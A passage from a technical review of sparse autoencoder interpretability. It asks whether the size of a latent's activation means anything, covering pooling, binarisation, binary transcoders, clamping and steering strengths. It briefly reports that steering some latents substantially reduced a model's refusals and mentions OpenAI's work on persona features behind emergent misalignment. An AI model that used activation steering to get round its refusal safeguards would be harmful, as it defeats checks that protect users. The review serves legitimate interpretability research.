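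Both the highest value in a sentence and the average of its non-zero values rose from each level to the next. This is some evidence that the latent's values can rank texts by how closely they relate to coffee, which is not quite the same as ranking them by the amount of coffee. The sentences at the highest level also tend to contain more coffee words than those below, so wording and level changed together. The test used only one latent and four sentences per level, so the result is best taken as a demonstration.

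The same latent responded less consistently to single words. In a paragraph about a café, it fired on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "ristretto", also a type of coffee. In a test of five coffee latents from the same layer, the labels were a poor guide to which latent would respond most. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each latent's label, rescaled the activation values, and added them up. Only two of the five lists got their highest total from the latent they were written for. The terms for "coffee and its cultural significance" scored 1.09 on that latent and 4.16 on the general coffee latent.

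In one paragraph, another latent, labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", fired strongly on "regret", "grief" and "sorrow", and more weakly on "heart", "mourning" and "ache". These values might reflect how typical each word is of the latent's main pattern, though one paragraph isn't enough to tell. They don't seem to track the intensity of sadness, since mourning is hardly a milder feeling than regret.

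None of these comparisons correlates activation values with people's ratings of intensity. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for 81 labels and 700 excerpts, but they asked how well the label described the excerpt, on a scale from 1 to 4, so a mildly irritated letter and a furious one could both get a 4 for the label "anger". They used the ratings to check their automatic scores, which correlated with the human ratings at up to 0.69.

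### Turning token values into one number

People rate whole texts, but a latent has a value on every token. Comparing the two requires a rule for combining the token values, called pooling, and the choice of rule can change the result. Here are three invented texts of four tokens each:

| Text | Token values | Maximum | Mean | Mean of non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
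| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |

A scores higher than B for anger by the maximum but lower by the mean. Averaging only the nonzero values, as Ronge and colleagues did for one of their measures, corrects for differences in length. But it gives C a lower score than A, even though C has the same values as A plus some extra anger activation on the second token.

The rule for combining a latent's activations across a letter into one score should match the question that people answered. The maximum is a sensible choice if they rated the letter's angriest moment, and the mean is better if they rated its overall tone. Researchers should choose the rule before looking at the results, since trying several and reporting the best one will exaggerate the correlation with people's ratings.

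Splitting words into tokens and adding a special marker at the start of every input can both distort a latent's pooled value. Every latent that Ronge and colleagues checked and found active on "cappuccino" fired only on the piece "app", so a mean over tokens is lower for a word that splits into more pieces. Some latents have very large values on the opening marker, including one labelled "monetary values and financial information" that reached 156. Their main coffee latent had a value on the marker similar to its values on coffee-related text, so a maximum that includes the marker could make a text about physics look as if it were about coffee.

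### A checking procedure

A test for one latent could start with, for example, 60 short letters, with three wordings for each combination of four topics and five levels of anger, the lowest being no anger. A language model can write the drafts, as in existing methods where a model writes texts to fit a label and researchers measure the response. Several people should then rate how angry each letter is without seeing the activation values, because a letter meant to be furious may not read that way.

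The set should also include letters that are intensely sad or excited but not angry, and some that are ambiguous. These letters make it possible to tell the four explanations apart. If the latent was chosen because it did well on some of the letters, the test should use different letters.

The first thing to measure is the rank correlation between values and ratings, which is 1 if they put the letters in exactly the same order. It is important to calculate it within each topic as well as for all letters together. The following invented results show why:

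| Anger rating | Value, parcel complaints | Value, complaints about neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlation is high, at 1 within each topic and 0.91 across all eight letters. But the angriest letter about neighbours has a value of 3, while a less angry one about a parcel has a value of 4. The value rises by 2 for each point of anger in letters about parcels, and by 1 in letters about neighbours. Anyone using this latent to compare customers' anger across topics would consistently underestimate how angry people are about their neighbours.

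Slopes should therefore be compared across topics and wordings to check whether the same value means about the same thing in each context. If the slopes differ, the latent may still be usable for ranking letters on one topic.

The share of zeros at each level is also worth reporting. Zeros suggest a threshold if they occur only among the mildest letters, but absorption or splitting if they occur among furious ones, especially if those letters are all about one topic. Other latents are almost never zero. Ronge and colleagues found one labelled as being about climate change that fires on about 97% of all tokens. A positive value on that latent is almost no evidence that the topic is present, so only the size of the value could be informative.

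Even a latent with a high rank correlation and stable slopes may not be proportional to anger. People who rate one letter 4 and another 2 don't necessarily mean the first is twice as angry. Prices and distances have real units and a true zero, so latents for these are better for testing whether twice the activation means twice the quantity.

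## What is lost when values are reduced to on or off

Binarising activation values is one way to test whether their sizes matter. It replaces every positive value with 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so a latent can only be on or off. If the values are much less useful for a task afterwards, their sizes carried information, but if they are just as useful, that task didn't need the sizes.

### What the test can show

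How much is lost depends on what the values are used for. Suppose a shop uses an anger latent to sort emails, and its value is 0 on calm emails and 2, 4 or 6 on angry ones. If the shop only wants to forward the angry emails to a manager, binarising the values loses nothing it needs. But if the manager wants to read the angriest emails first, the binarised values can't be used to rank them, because every angry email now has a value of 1.

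Reducing activation values to on or off may add little reconstruction error even if the latent tracks anger perfectly. Suppose the values 2, 4 and 6 are equally common and the decoder adds a vector of length 4 every time. The mean squared error is then 2.7, the variance of the three values, which is only 14% of their mean square of 18.7. A small increase in reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the sizes mean nothing.

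A large loss from binarising shows that the activation sizes carried information, but not that they measured the labelled concept. For example, the "dog" latent that had mixed in some of the poodle feature activated more strongly on poodles than on beagles. Binarising it would raise the reconstruction error, even though that difference didn't reflect how strongly the concept "dog" was present.

Binarising the activation values of a trained SAE removes information that its latents were trained to represent. An SAE trained with on-or-off values from the start can learn different latents to compensate.

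### Binary SAEs and transcoders

Quirke and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with on-or-off values from the start. After the TopK step, they set each remaining positive value to 1, so the decoder adds either a latent's whole column or nothing. They trained it with a straight-through estimator, as in JumpReLU training.

Most of their results concern transcoders. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but predicts the output of one language model component from that component's input, instead of reproducing the input. Here the component was an MLP, the block of neurons in each layer that processes each token separately. Their transcoders also had a direct linear path from input to output. They trained binary transcoders and ordinary ones with continuous values on two small open models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

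One latent in an ordinary transcoder for the smaller model illustrates the problem they wanted to solve. In the top seven deciles of its activation range, it fires inside docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers write within their code. In the lower deciles, it also fires in various contexts unrelated to code, so a low value doesn't mean that the text is weakly related to docstrings.

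Quirke and colleagues compared the two designs by labelling 400 latents in each transcoder and testing the labels with Paulo and colleagues' method, using Llama 3.1 as the language model. Besides detection, they used a test called fuzzing, in which Llama judged whether a highlighted token activated the latent. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary transcoders scored at least as well as the continuous ones in every layer and at every number of active latents.

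Inserting a binary transcoder into the language model harmed its predictions more than inserting a continuous one did. The binary transcoders also had more latents that fired extremely often, and these tended to have low scores. In layer 9, the binary transcoder's most frequent latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no latent in the continuous transcoder fired on more than 10%.

A few such latents hardly affect an average that counts every latent equally, but they greatly affect one that weights each latent by how often it fires. Suppose a binary transcoder has 99 latents that fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one that fires on 50% and scores 0.5. Its plain average is 0.90, but its weighted average is 0.77. A continuous transcoder whose 100 latents all fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.8 would average 0.80 either way, which is worse than the binary transcoder before weighting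 and better after it. The same reversal occurred on SmolLM2-135M, where the continuous transcoders did slightly better after weighting.

It did not occur on the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B:

| Score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from a single training run, while each setting on the smaller model had three. Even so, they make it hard to accept the paper's general conclusion that frequent latents cancel out the benefit of binarising.

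### Does the mixing only move elsewhere?

A unit is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, as the docstring latent does at low values. Quirke and colleagues hypothesise that binary transcoders move the information from these low values into the frequent latents. If so, it may be impossible to remove polysemanticity from a neural network's activations, which they "suspect but cannot prove".

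They didn't check whether the frequent latents carry the same information as the low values, and there is at least one other explanation. Some quantities, such as how predictable the next word is, vary on every token. A binary latent can only split such a quantity at a threshold. If the threshold is at the median, the latent fires on half of all tokens, and many of the texts just above it look like those just below it. A labelling model would probably find no pattern, even though the latent responds to only one thing. The frequent latents might therefore hold sizes that the other latents can no longer express.

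To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could build synthetic vectors from features that each represent one concept and vary in intensity, then train a binary SAE on the vectors. If frequent latents with no obvious meaning still appeared, researchers would not need polysemanticity to explain them.

The language model seems to use the frequent latents, whatever they represent. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by their fuzzing scores, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and ablated one group at a time. All but two groups, both made up of very interpretable latents, had similar effects on the model's predictions. The latents that are hardest to explain therefore affect predictions about as much per activation as most of the others.

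The frequent latents may also have improved the other latents' scores. With k fixed at 32, at most 32 latents can be on for each token, and latents that fire on half of all tokens take up a large share of those places. The other latents must fire less often, which could make them narrower and easier to label.

A binary latent can score highly without detecting its concept reliably. Quirke and colleagues examined a latent with perfect scores that was labelled as responding to the verb "search". It failed to fire on several uses of "search" and related words in the same excerpts where it fired on others. The scores did not reflect these failures because the test's negative examples were random texts, which rarely mention searching.

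Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary transcoders or SAEs for most purposes. They suggest combining binary and continuous latents, since some concepts are best expressed as continuous values.

### On-or-off latents in classifiers

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the size of activation values matters for yes-or-no classification. They used the sparse probing task from SAEBench, which trains classifiers on a few latents at a time. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions.

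| Layer of SmolLM2-135M | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The binary transcoders did better in three of the four layers, both before and after fine-tuning. (The paper's text says they did worse before fine-tuning, which contradicts its table.) Latents trained to be on or off can therefore be good inputs for a classifier.

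Binarising a finished SAE gave a different result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE latents for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or ungrammatical sentences. They chose yes-or-no tasks because researchers mostly think of latents as on or off. The classifiers generally did no better than simpler ones trained on the model's own vectors.

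One experiment, on 60 of the tasks, trained classifiers on the maximum activations of 128 latents over all the tokens in a text. It then repeated the training with every maximum above 1 replaced by 1 and the rest by 0. The classifiers trained on the binarised values performed worse, though the paper's conclusion is milder, stating that binarising "does not significantly help".

The size of a value can help answer a yes-or-no question even if it doesn't measure how strongly a concept is present. Suppose a spam latent's highest values are 0 and 1.5 on two ordinary messages and 3 and 5 on two spam messages. Kantamneni and colleagues scored classifiers by how often they rank a positive example above a negative one, so this latent would score 1. If its values are reduced to on or off at a threshold of 1, the ordinary message at 1.5 ties with the spam, and the score falls to 0.75. The larger values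 were better evidence of spam, as with the Arabic-script latent, but the message at 5 needn't be spammier than the one at 3.

Part of the loss may come from using the same threshold for latents with very different ranges. A classifier given the original values can adjust to each latent's scale.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran this experiment because Jack Gallifant and others had reported in 2025 that binarising improved their classifiers. Unlike Kantamneni's study, Gallifant's used all of an SAE's latents and focused on safety-related tasks. According to Quirke and colleagues, Gallifant's group also summed each latent's values over the text, instead of taking the maximum, before applying the threshold of 1. A latent with a value of 0.4 on each of three tokens counts as on if the values are summed (1.2), but off if the maximum is used (0.4). A binarised sum therefore reflects how often a latent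 fires as well as how strongly, and the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Keeping more than one level

Values can also be rounded less drastically. Quirke and colleagues mention that Kola Ayonrinde and others rounded the activation values of finished SAEs to 8 bits to store them efficiently. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so a latent that ranges from 0 to 20 has steps of about 0.08, and rounding changes a value of 4 by less than 1%.

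Most purposes probably need far fewer levels. Suppose a latent's active values are spread evenly between 0 and its maximum, and we round each one to the nearest of n evenly spaced levels. The mean squared error is then 1/(4n²) of the mean square of the values:

| Levels for an active latent | Share lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 0.1% |

Real latents often have many weak activations and few strong ones, which makes a single "on" value less accurate. If the active values follow an exponential distribution, for example, replacing them all with their mean gives a mean squared error equal to 50% of the mean squared activation.

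Rounding a latent's activation values to different numbers of levels would show how much of their precision is meaningful. If an anger latent ranked letters as well with three levels as with 256, a reader could use it to distinguish calm, mildly angry and very angry letters, but the difference between values of 4.1 and 4.3 would mean nothing.

### The case for ignoring size

Carlson's choice to record only whether a latent fired is cautious, since it avoids relying on activation size, which he considers poorly understood. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* goes further and argues that differences in size can be a defect. If a latent represents several concepts at different magnitudes, the SAE has failed to separate them, and an evaluation should penalise it.

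The study compares SAE latents for two image models with human annotations of photographs, such as whether a bird has a striped breast. For each annotated concept, a search picks the latent that best matches the photographs showing the concept, then the one that best matches those the first latent missed, and so on, up to three latents. The search counts the concept as present if any of these latents is on. The study also compares this search with a standard one that uses the full activation values.

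On photographs of everyday scenes, the two searches did about equally well in small and medium SAEs, and the binary search did better in the largest. On the bird photographs, the search with full values was hardly better than the same search on an untrained SAE, while the binary search did much better. The researchers also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the chosen latents switched on or off. The binary search did better on this test at almost every SAE size.

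These results count less against graded values than they seem to, because the human annotations were binary too. The researchers give this as a reason the binary search did better. Suppose a "striped" latent has values of 2 and 10 on two striped birds and 0 on all other birds. Reduced to on or off, it matches the annotations perfectly. But a search that uses the full values has to multiply 2 and 10 by the same number to get as close as possible to 1 for both birds. The best multiplier is 0.115, which gives 0.23 and 1.15 and leaves 31% of the squared target unexplained. The latent scores worse only because its value varies, and that variation might reflect how striped the birds are.

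The editing test also ignores the size of the activation. If an edit removed most of a bird's stripes and the latent fell from 10 to 1, the test would record no change.

The argument about mixed concepts applies to only some latents. If a latent has low values on wolves and high values on huskies, binarising it reveals that it mixes two concepts, because it is on for both animals and matches neither label well. A latent that measures how striped a bird is represents a single concept. Binarising doesn't penalise this latent for varying, but it discards the order of its values, so the latent gets no credit for ranking birds by how striped they are.

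Ignoring the size of activations is a problem even when only a concept's presence matters, because the weakest and least reliable activations then count as much as the strongest. Raising the threshold for counting a feature as on helps, but choosing that threshold requires some knowledge of what the sizes indicate.

After each token is binarised, a whole text can still get a graded score, which is the share of its tokens on which the latent is active. If an anger latent fires on 30 of 100 tokens in one letter and 5 of 100 in another, the letters score 30% and 5%. This share measures how much of the letter is angry rather than how angry it gets, so one furious sentence in a long, polite letter would have little effect on the score.

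### The case for explaining size

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that showing a latent fires if and only if a concept is present does not fully explain it, because the latent can fire at a very wide range of strengths. A full explanation must also account for the strength or claim that it does not matter. Binarising the activations can test that claim.

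They applied this test to language models they had trained at OpenAI on Python code, with most of the weights held at zero. They binarised individual neurons and channels of the model, which they call nodes, rather than SAE latents. Each of the 20 simple tasks they used requires a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they first removed every node that the model didn't need to reach a fixed level of performance.

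They then replaced each remaining node's value with one of two learned levels, depending on whether the value was below or above their midpoint. For example, if the levels were 0.5 and 4.5, values of 3 and 9 would both become 4.5. Learned levels can approximate a node's values more closely than 0 and 1 because they can fit its usual range.

Models could still perform many tasks with binarised nodes, but the results were very noisy. Models with more total weights tended to do better when the number of non-zero weights stayed the same. Allowing more non-zero weights in a model of fixed size also helped, but each task then needed more nodes, so the models whose computations were easiest to trace were not the easiest to binarise.

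Some nodes could be understood but apparently not binarised. One had three distinct activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within another list. The activations of others rose steadily through the text, which made the model pay more attention to recent tokens. Binarising these nodes would discard differences in activation whose meaning is known. These examples come from informal inspection, but they indicate that a graded value is not always a sign of mixed concepts.

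A successful binarisation shows only that on or off is enough for the task tested. Choosing between two continuations may only require telling two cases apart, and the size of the same node's activation could matter on other tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, taken from causal scrubbing, that swapping two values that supposedly mean the same thing should not affect the model's performance. Their models met it on some tasks but not consistently. For an anger latent, the equivalent test would be to replace a value of 3 on one email with a value of 9 from another and see whether the language model's output changes.

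## Whether changing the value changes the model's behaviour by degrees

A latent's values can correlate with how angry emails are even if the model never uses their size. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the value and see what happens to the output. Suppose we raise an anger latent step by step while the model answers a complaint, and record how often the reply opens with an apology. Here are three invented results:

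| Value set | Model ignores it | Model uses it as a switch | Model uses it by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 30% | 80% | 65% |
| 6 | 30% | 80% | 80% |

All three latents could rank emails by anger equally well, so any of them would work for sorting emails. The difference between them matters for explaining or controlling the model's replies.

### Setting a latent to a chosen value

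Templeton and colleagues set latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to fixed values, which they call clamping. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record its vector, x.
2. Compute the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the error, x − x̂.
3. Replace the chosen latent's value fᵢ with a number c, leave the other latents alone, and decode.
4. Add the error back and let the rest of the model run on the result.

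Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, so the new vector is

x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Without the fourth step, the SAE's reconstruction error would also affect the output. The number c can be negative, which subtracts the latent's direction.

Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to the same value at every token. If an anger latent would naturally have values of 0, 0, 5 and 1 on four tokens, clamping it to 5 gives 5 on all four. Clamping to a value within the natural range can therefore still produce an unnatural pattern across tokens.

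Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because they use different units. Templeton and colleagues measure c in multiples of the latent's highest value on the SAE's training data. Ronge and colleagues multiply the latent's decoder vector directly by the coefficient, so a strength of 2 in their tests doesn't mean twice the maximum. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the typical scale of the activations at the SAE's layer as its unit.

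### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Other latents also had effects that matched their labels. With the "code error" latent at 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message for code that worked. With the latent at −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the output of buggy code as if the bug had been fixed.

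These results are good evidence that a label based on what activates a latent can also describe what the latent does. But each example compares normal behaviour with one or two extreme settings, so it can't show whether the effect grows steadily in between.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent beyond its observed values to get interesting results, and the strength they needed varied from latent to latent. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times a latent's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

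### Why extreme values say little about natural ones

Templeton and colleagues suspect they needed such high values because they changed only one latent at a time. A real passage about the bridge would probably also activate latents for San Francisco, landmarks and suspension bridges. The clamped latent has to change the model's behaviour without them, so its effect at 10 times the maximum is a poor guide to what it contributes on ordinary text.

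Large values also weaken everything else in the vector once the model rescales it for the next layer. Suppose a latent has a maximum of 2, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to it and has a length of 10. After rescaling the whole vector to length one, the two parts have these lengths:

| Clamped value | Latent's part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (half the maximum) | 0.10 | 0.995 |
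| 2 (the maximum) | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 20 (10 times) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 (20 times) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 200 (100 times) | 0.999 | 0.05 |

Within the natural range, doubling the value almost doubles the latent's contribution and barely changes the rest. Doubling the value from 20 to 40 adds only 9% to the latent's contribution but nearly halves everything else. A model whose behaviour changes gradually with the value within the natural range could therefore seem to stop responding to increases at high values, and then produce incoherent text.

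### What happens across a range of strengths

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) looked for the lowest strength at which each of 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B changed the model's behaviour by a set amount, in tests related to refusing requests. Most did so at strengths between 2 and 10, with a median of 3, but 12 never did at the positive strengths tried. Steering with those 12 at a strength of −20 still reduced refusals substantially. Adding the same amount of two latents can therefore have very different effects, which is another reason not to treat equal values on two latents as equally important.

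More strength doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model along five traits and found three patterns:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the model's behaviour suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a new, stable kind of behaviour.
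- For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user, and no strength replaced it with anything else.

The study steered with directions from trained probes, passed through an SAE, so these patterns may not hold for single latents. It argues that whether the model stays coherent depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, because at a multiplier of 3 the autonomy vector worked but the deference vector made the model incoherent. However, the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so the same multiplier made a much larger change, and size alone could explain the difference.

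Ronge and colleagues tested single latents in Llama 3.1 8B by asking the model to continue a short sentence:

| Latent's label | Strength | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | Baseball |
| | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Coffee and health | 0 | A margarita |
| | 5 | Coffee |
| | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| | 8 | Hot tea, then coffee, with faulty grammar |
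| Pigeons and airborne topics | 0 | Hummingbird |
| | 2, 5 and 10 | American robin |

Steering with the tennis latent changed the topic to the wrong sport before the right one. The pigeon latent fires on "Racing Pigeon", but steering with it never made the model name a pigeon. Each row comes from one prompt and a short continuation, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

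Reading the continuation can also make a gradual effect look abrupt. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "baseball" and "tennis" are the only candidates, "tennis" starts 3 points behind, and each unit of the latent adds 1 point to its score. The probability of "tennis" is then 1/(1 + e^(3 − c)):

| Strength, c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
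|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tennis" | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Under the same intervention, the score rises in equal steps, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and the most likely word switches at a strength of 3. A study of graded effects should therefore report scores or probabilities over many prompts, and most of the strengths it tests should be within the latent's natural range.

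Most steering studies aim instead to produce a clear change without making the model's output incoherent. In *Persona Features*, OpenAI's researchers first steered with 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 that most affected the behaviour they were studying, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one that left no more than 10% of the output incoherent. This is a sensible way to find latents that can control behaviour, but it means the reported misalignment scores were measured at different strengths for different latents.

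Coherence alone is a weak test of steering. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, steering 29 latents at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to scores on a general-knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that steering a latent with no effect at all would not lower the scores either.

### When response and effect come apart

Even without steering, a latent's value can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, and they set each active latent to zero to measure how much it favoured that answer over Albany. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The "California" latent had one of the five largest effects but ranked 97th by activation.

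Over this prompt and one other, activation values had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effects of removing latents. Attribution, which takes less compute to estimate a latent's influence on a particular output, had a correlation of about 0.81 with those effects. The 0.12 correlation is across different latents, so it doesn't rule out that a higher value of the "California" latent would make the model favour Sacramento more. A very active latent may also affect some other part of the output.

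*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests smaller changes. It selects SAE directions by a coefficient, then compares that coefficient with the effect of steering each direction up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

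Part of the gap came from omitted variables, which are other quantities that vary together with the one measured. If angry emails also tend to contain legal threats, and the model apologises because of the threats, the anger latent will predict apologies without causing them. An attribution score predicted the direction of the effect much better. Its sign matched the steering result in 753 of 756 cases at 2 standard deviations and in 712 at 10. So steering in this study usually kept pushing the output the same way as the strength increased, but the matching signs don't show that the effect kept growing.

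*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents that mainly influence the next tokens, and scores each latent on both roles. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, steering with latents that had high input scores but low output scores had no meaningful influence on the text. Latents with high output scores worked better and left the text more fluent, even when their input scores were low. Choosing a latent by its top examples can therefore pick one that activates on angry text but doesn't make a reply angrier when used for steering.

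How strongly a latent responds to a concept can also match how strongly it affects behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to turn a green traffic light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how much each latent in a driving model changed. It then increased the same latents directly. Latents that had risen more after an edit also tended to increase braking more. The researchers chose latents that responded strongly to the edits, so the result may not hold for other latents. The study also compared latents with one another, and didn't test whether doubling one latent's value doubles the braking.

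### Latents that never fire but can still steer

In the toy network he had used to measure shrinkage, Bal found that a latent could match a feature's direction but never fire when that feature was present. He counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. He then presented each feature on its own 500 times. If the matching latent never fired, he called the match causally inert, because the latent's value was already zero and setting it to zero couldn't change anything.

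In a well-trained TopK SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had inert matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a worse SAE, the figure was 3 of 18. (The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts every matched pair, including those below the 0.90 bar.)

The toy network had stored the affected features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. That latent fired on every example of one feature and never on the other, because the encoder can't output a negative value. However, forcing the latent to a negative value brought back the second feature. In the good SAE, this raised the second feature 203 times as much as it moved the other features on average in one case, and 310 times as much in the other. The latent could therefore control the second feature precisely, even though a value of zero didn't indicate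 whether that feature was present.

This mechanism depends on opposite pairs, and it is unclear how common they are in language models. Bal checked an SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. Seven latents are too few to estimate a rate, but the inert one is a reason to test reading and steering separately for any latent someone plans to rely on.

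### Nesting depth in a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI give the clearest account of a model using the size of an activation value as a matter of degree. They traced the steps by which one of the weight-sparse models from their binarisation tests finishes a Python list. The value they traced is a channel, or one entry of the model's own activation vector, not an SAE latent. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a list inside another list needs two.

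The model solves this in three steps:

1. *Detection.* Each opening bracket produces a signal.
2. *Averaging.* An attention head, a component that collects information from earlier tokens, averages this signal over the whole text so far. It writes the average to a channel whose size represents nesting depth.
3. *Thresholding.* A later attention head compares the depth signal with a fixed alternative, called an attention sink, that absorbs its attention when the signal is weak. When the signal is strong enough, the head's output makes the model write two brackets.

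A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this works and how it fails. Each opening bracket has a signal of 1, and every other token has a signal of 0. The share of its attention that the later head gives to tokens other than the sink is 1/(1 + e^(15 − 100a)), where a is the average signal.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average, a | Attention away from sink | Brackets written |
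|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.7% | One, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 99.3% | Two, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.7% | One, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 99.3% | Two, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Longer lists diluted the average until the model closed a nested list with a single bracket, and these errors tracked the size of the depth channel's value. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so this weakness isn't limited to models with sparse weights.

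The depth channel varies by degrees, but on this task the later head turns it into a yes-or-no decision. A small change in the channel can reverse the output near the threshold but has almost no effect far from it. The channel's size also ranks lists by depth only when the texts are about equally long. An SAE latent that copied the channel perfectly would have the same limitation, so its low value on a long nested list would match the model's signal but understate how deeply the code is nested.
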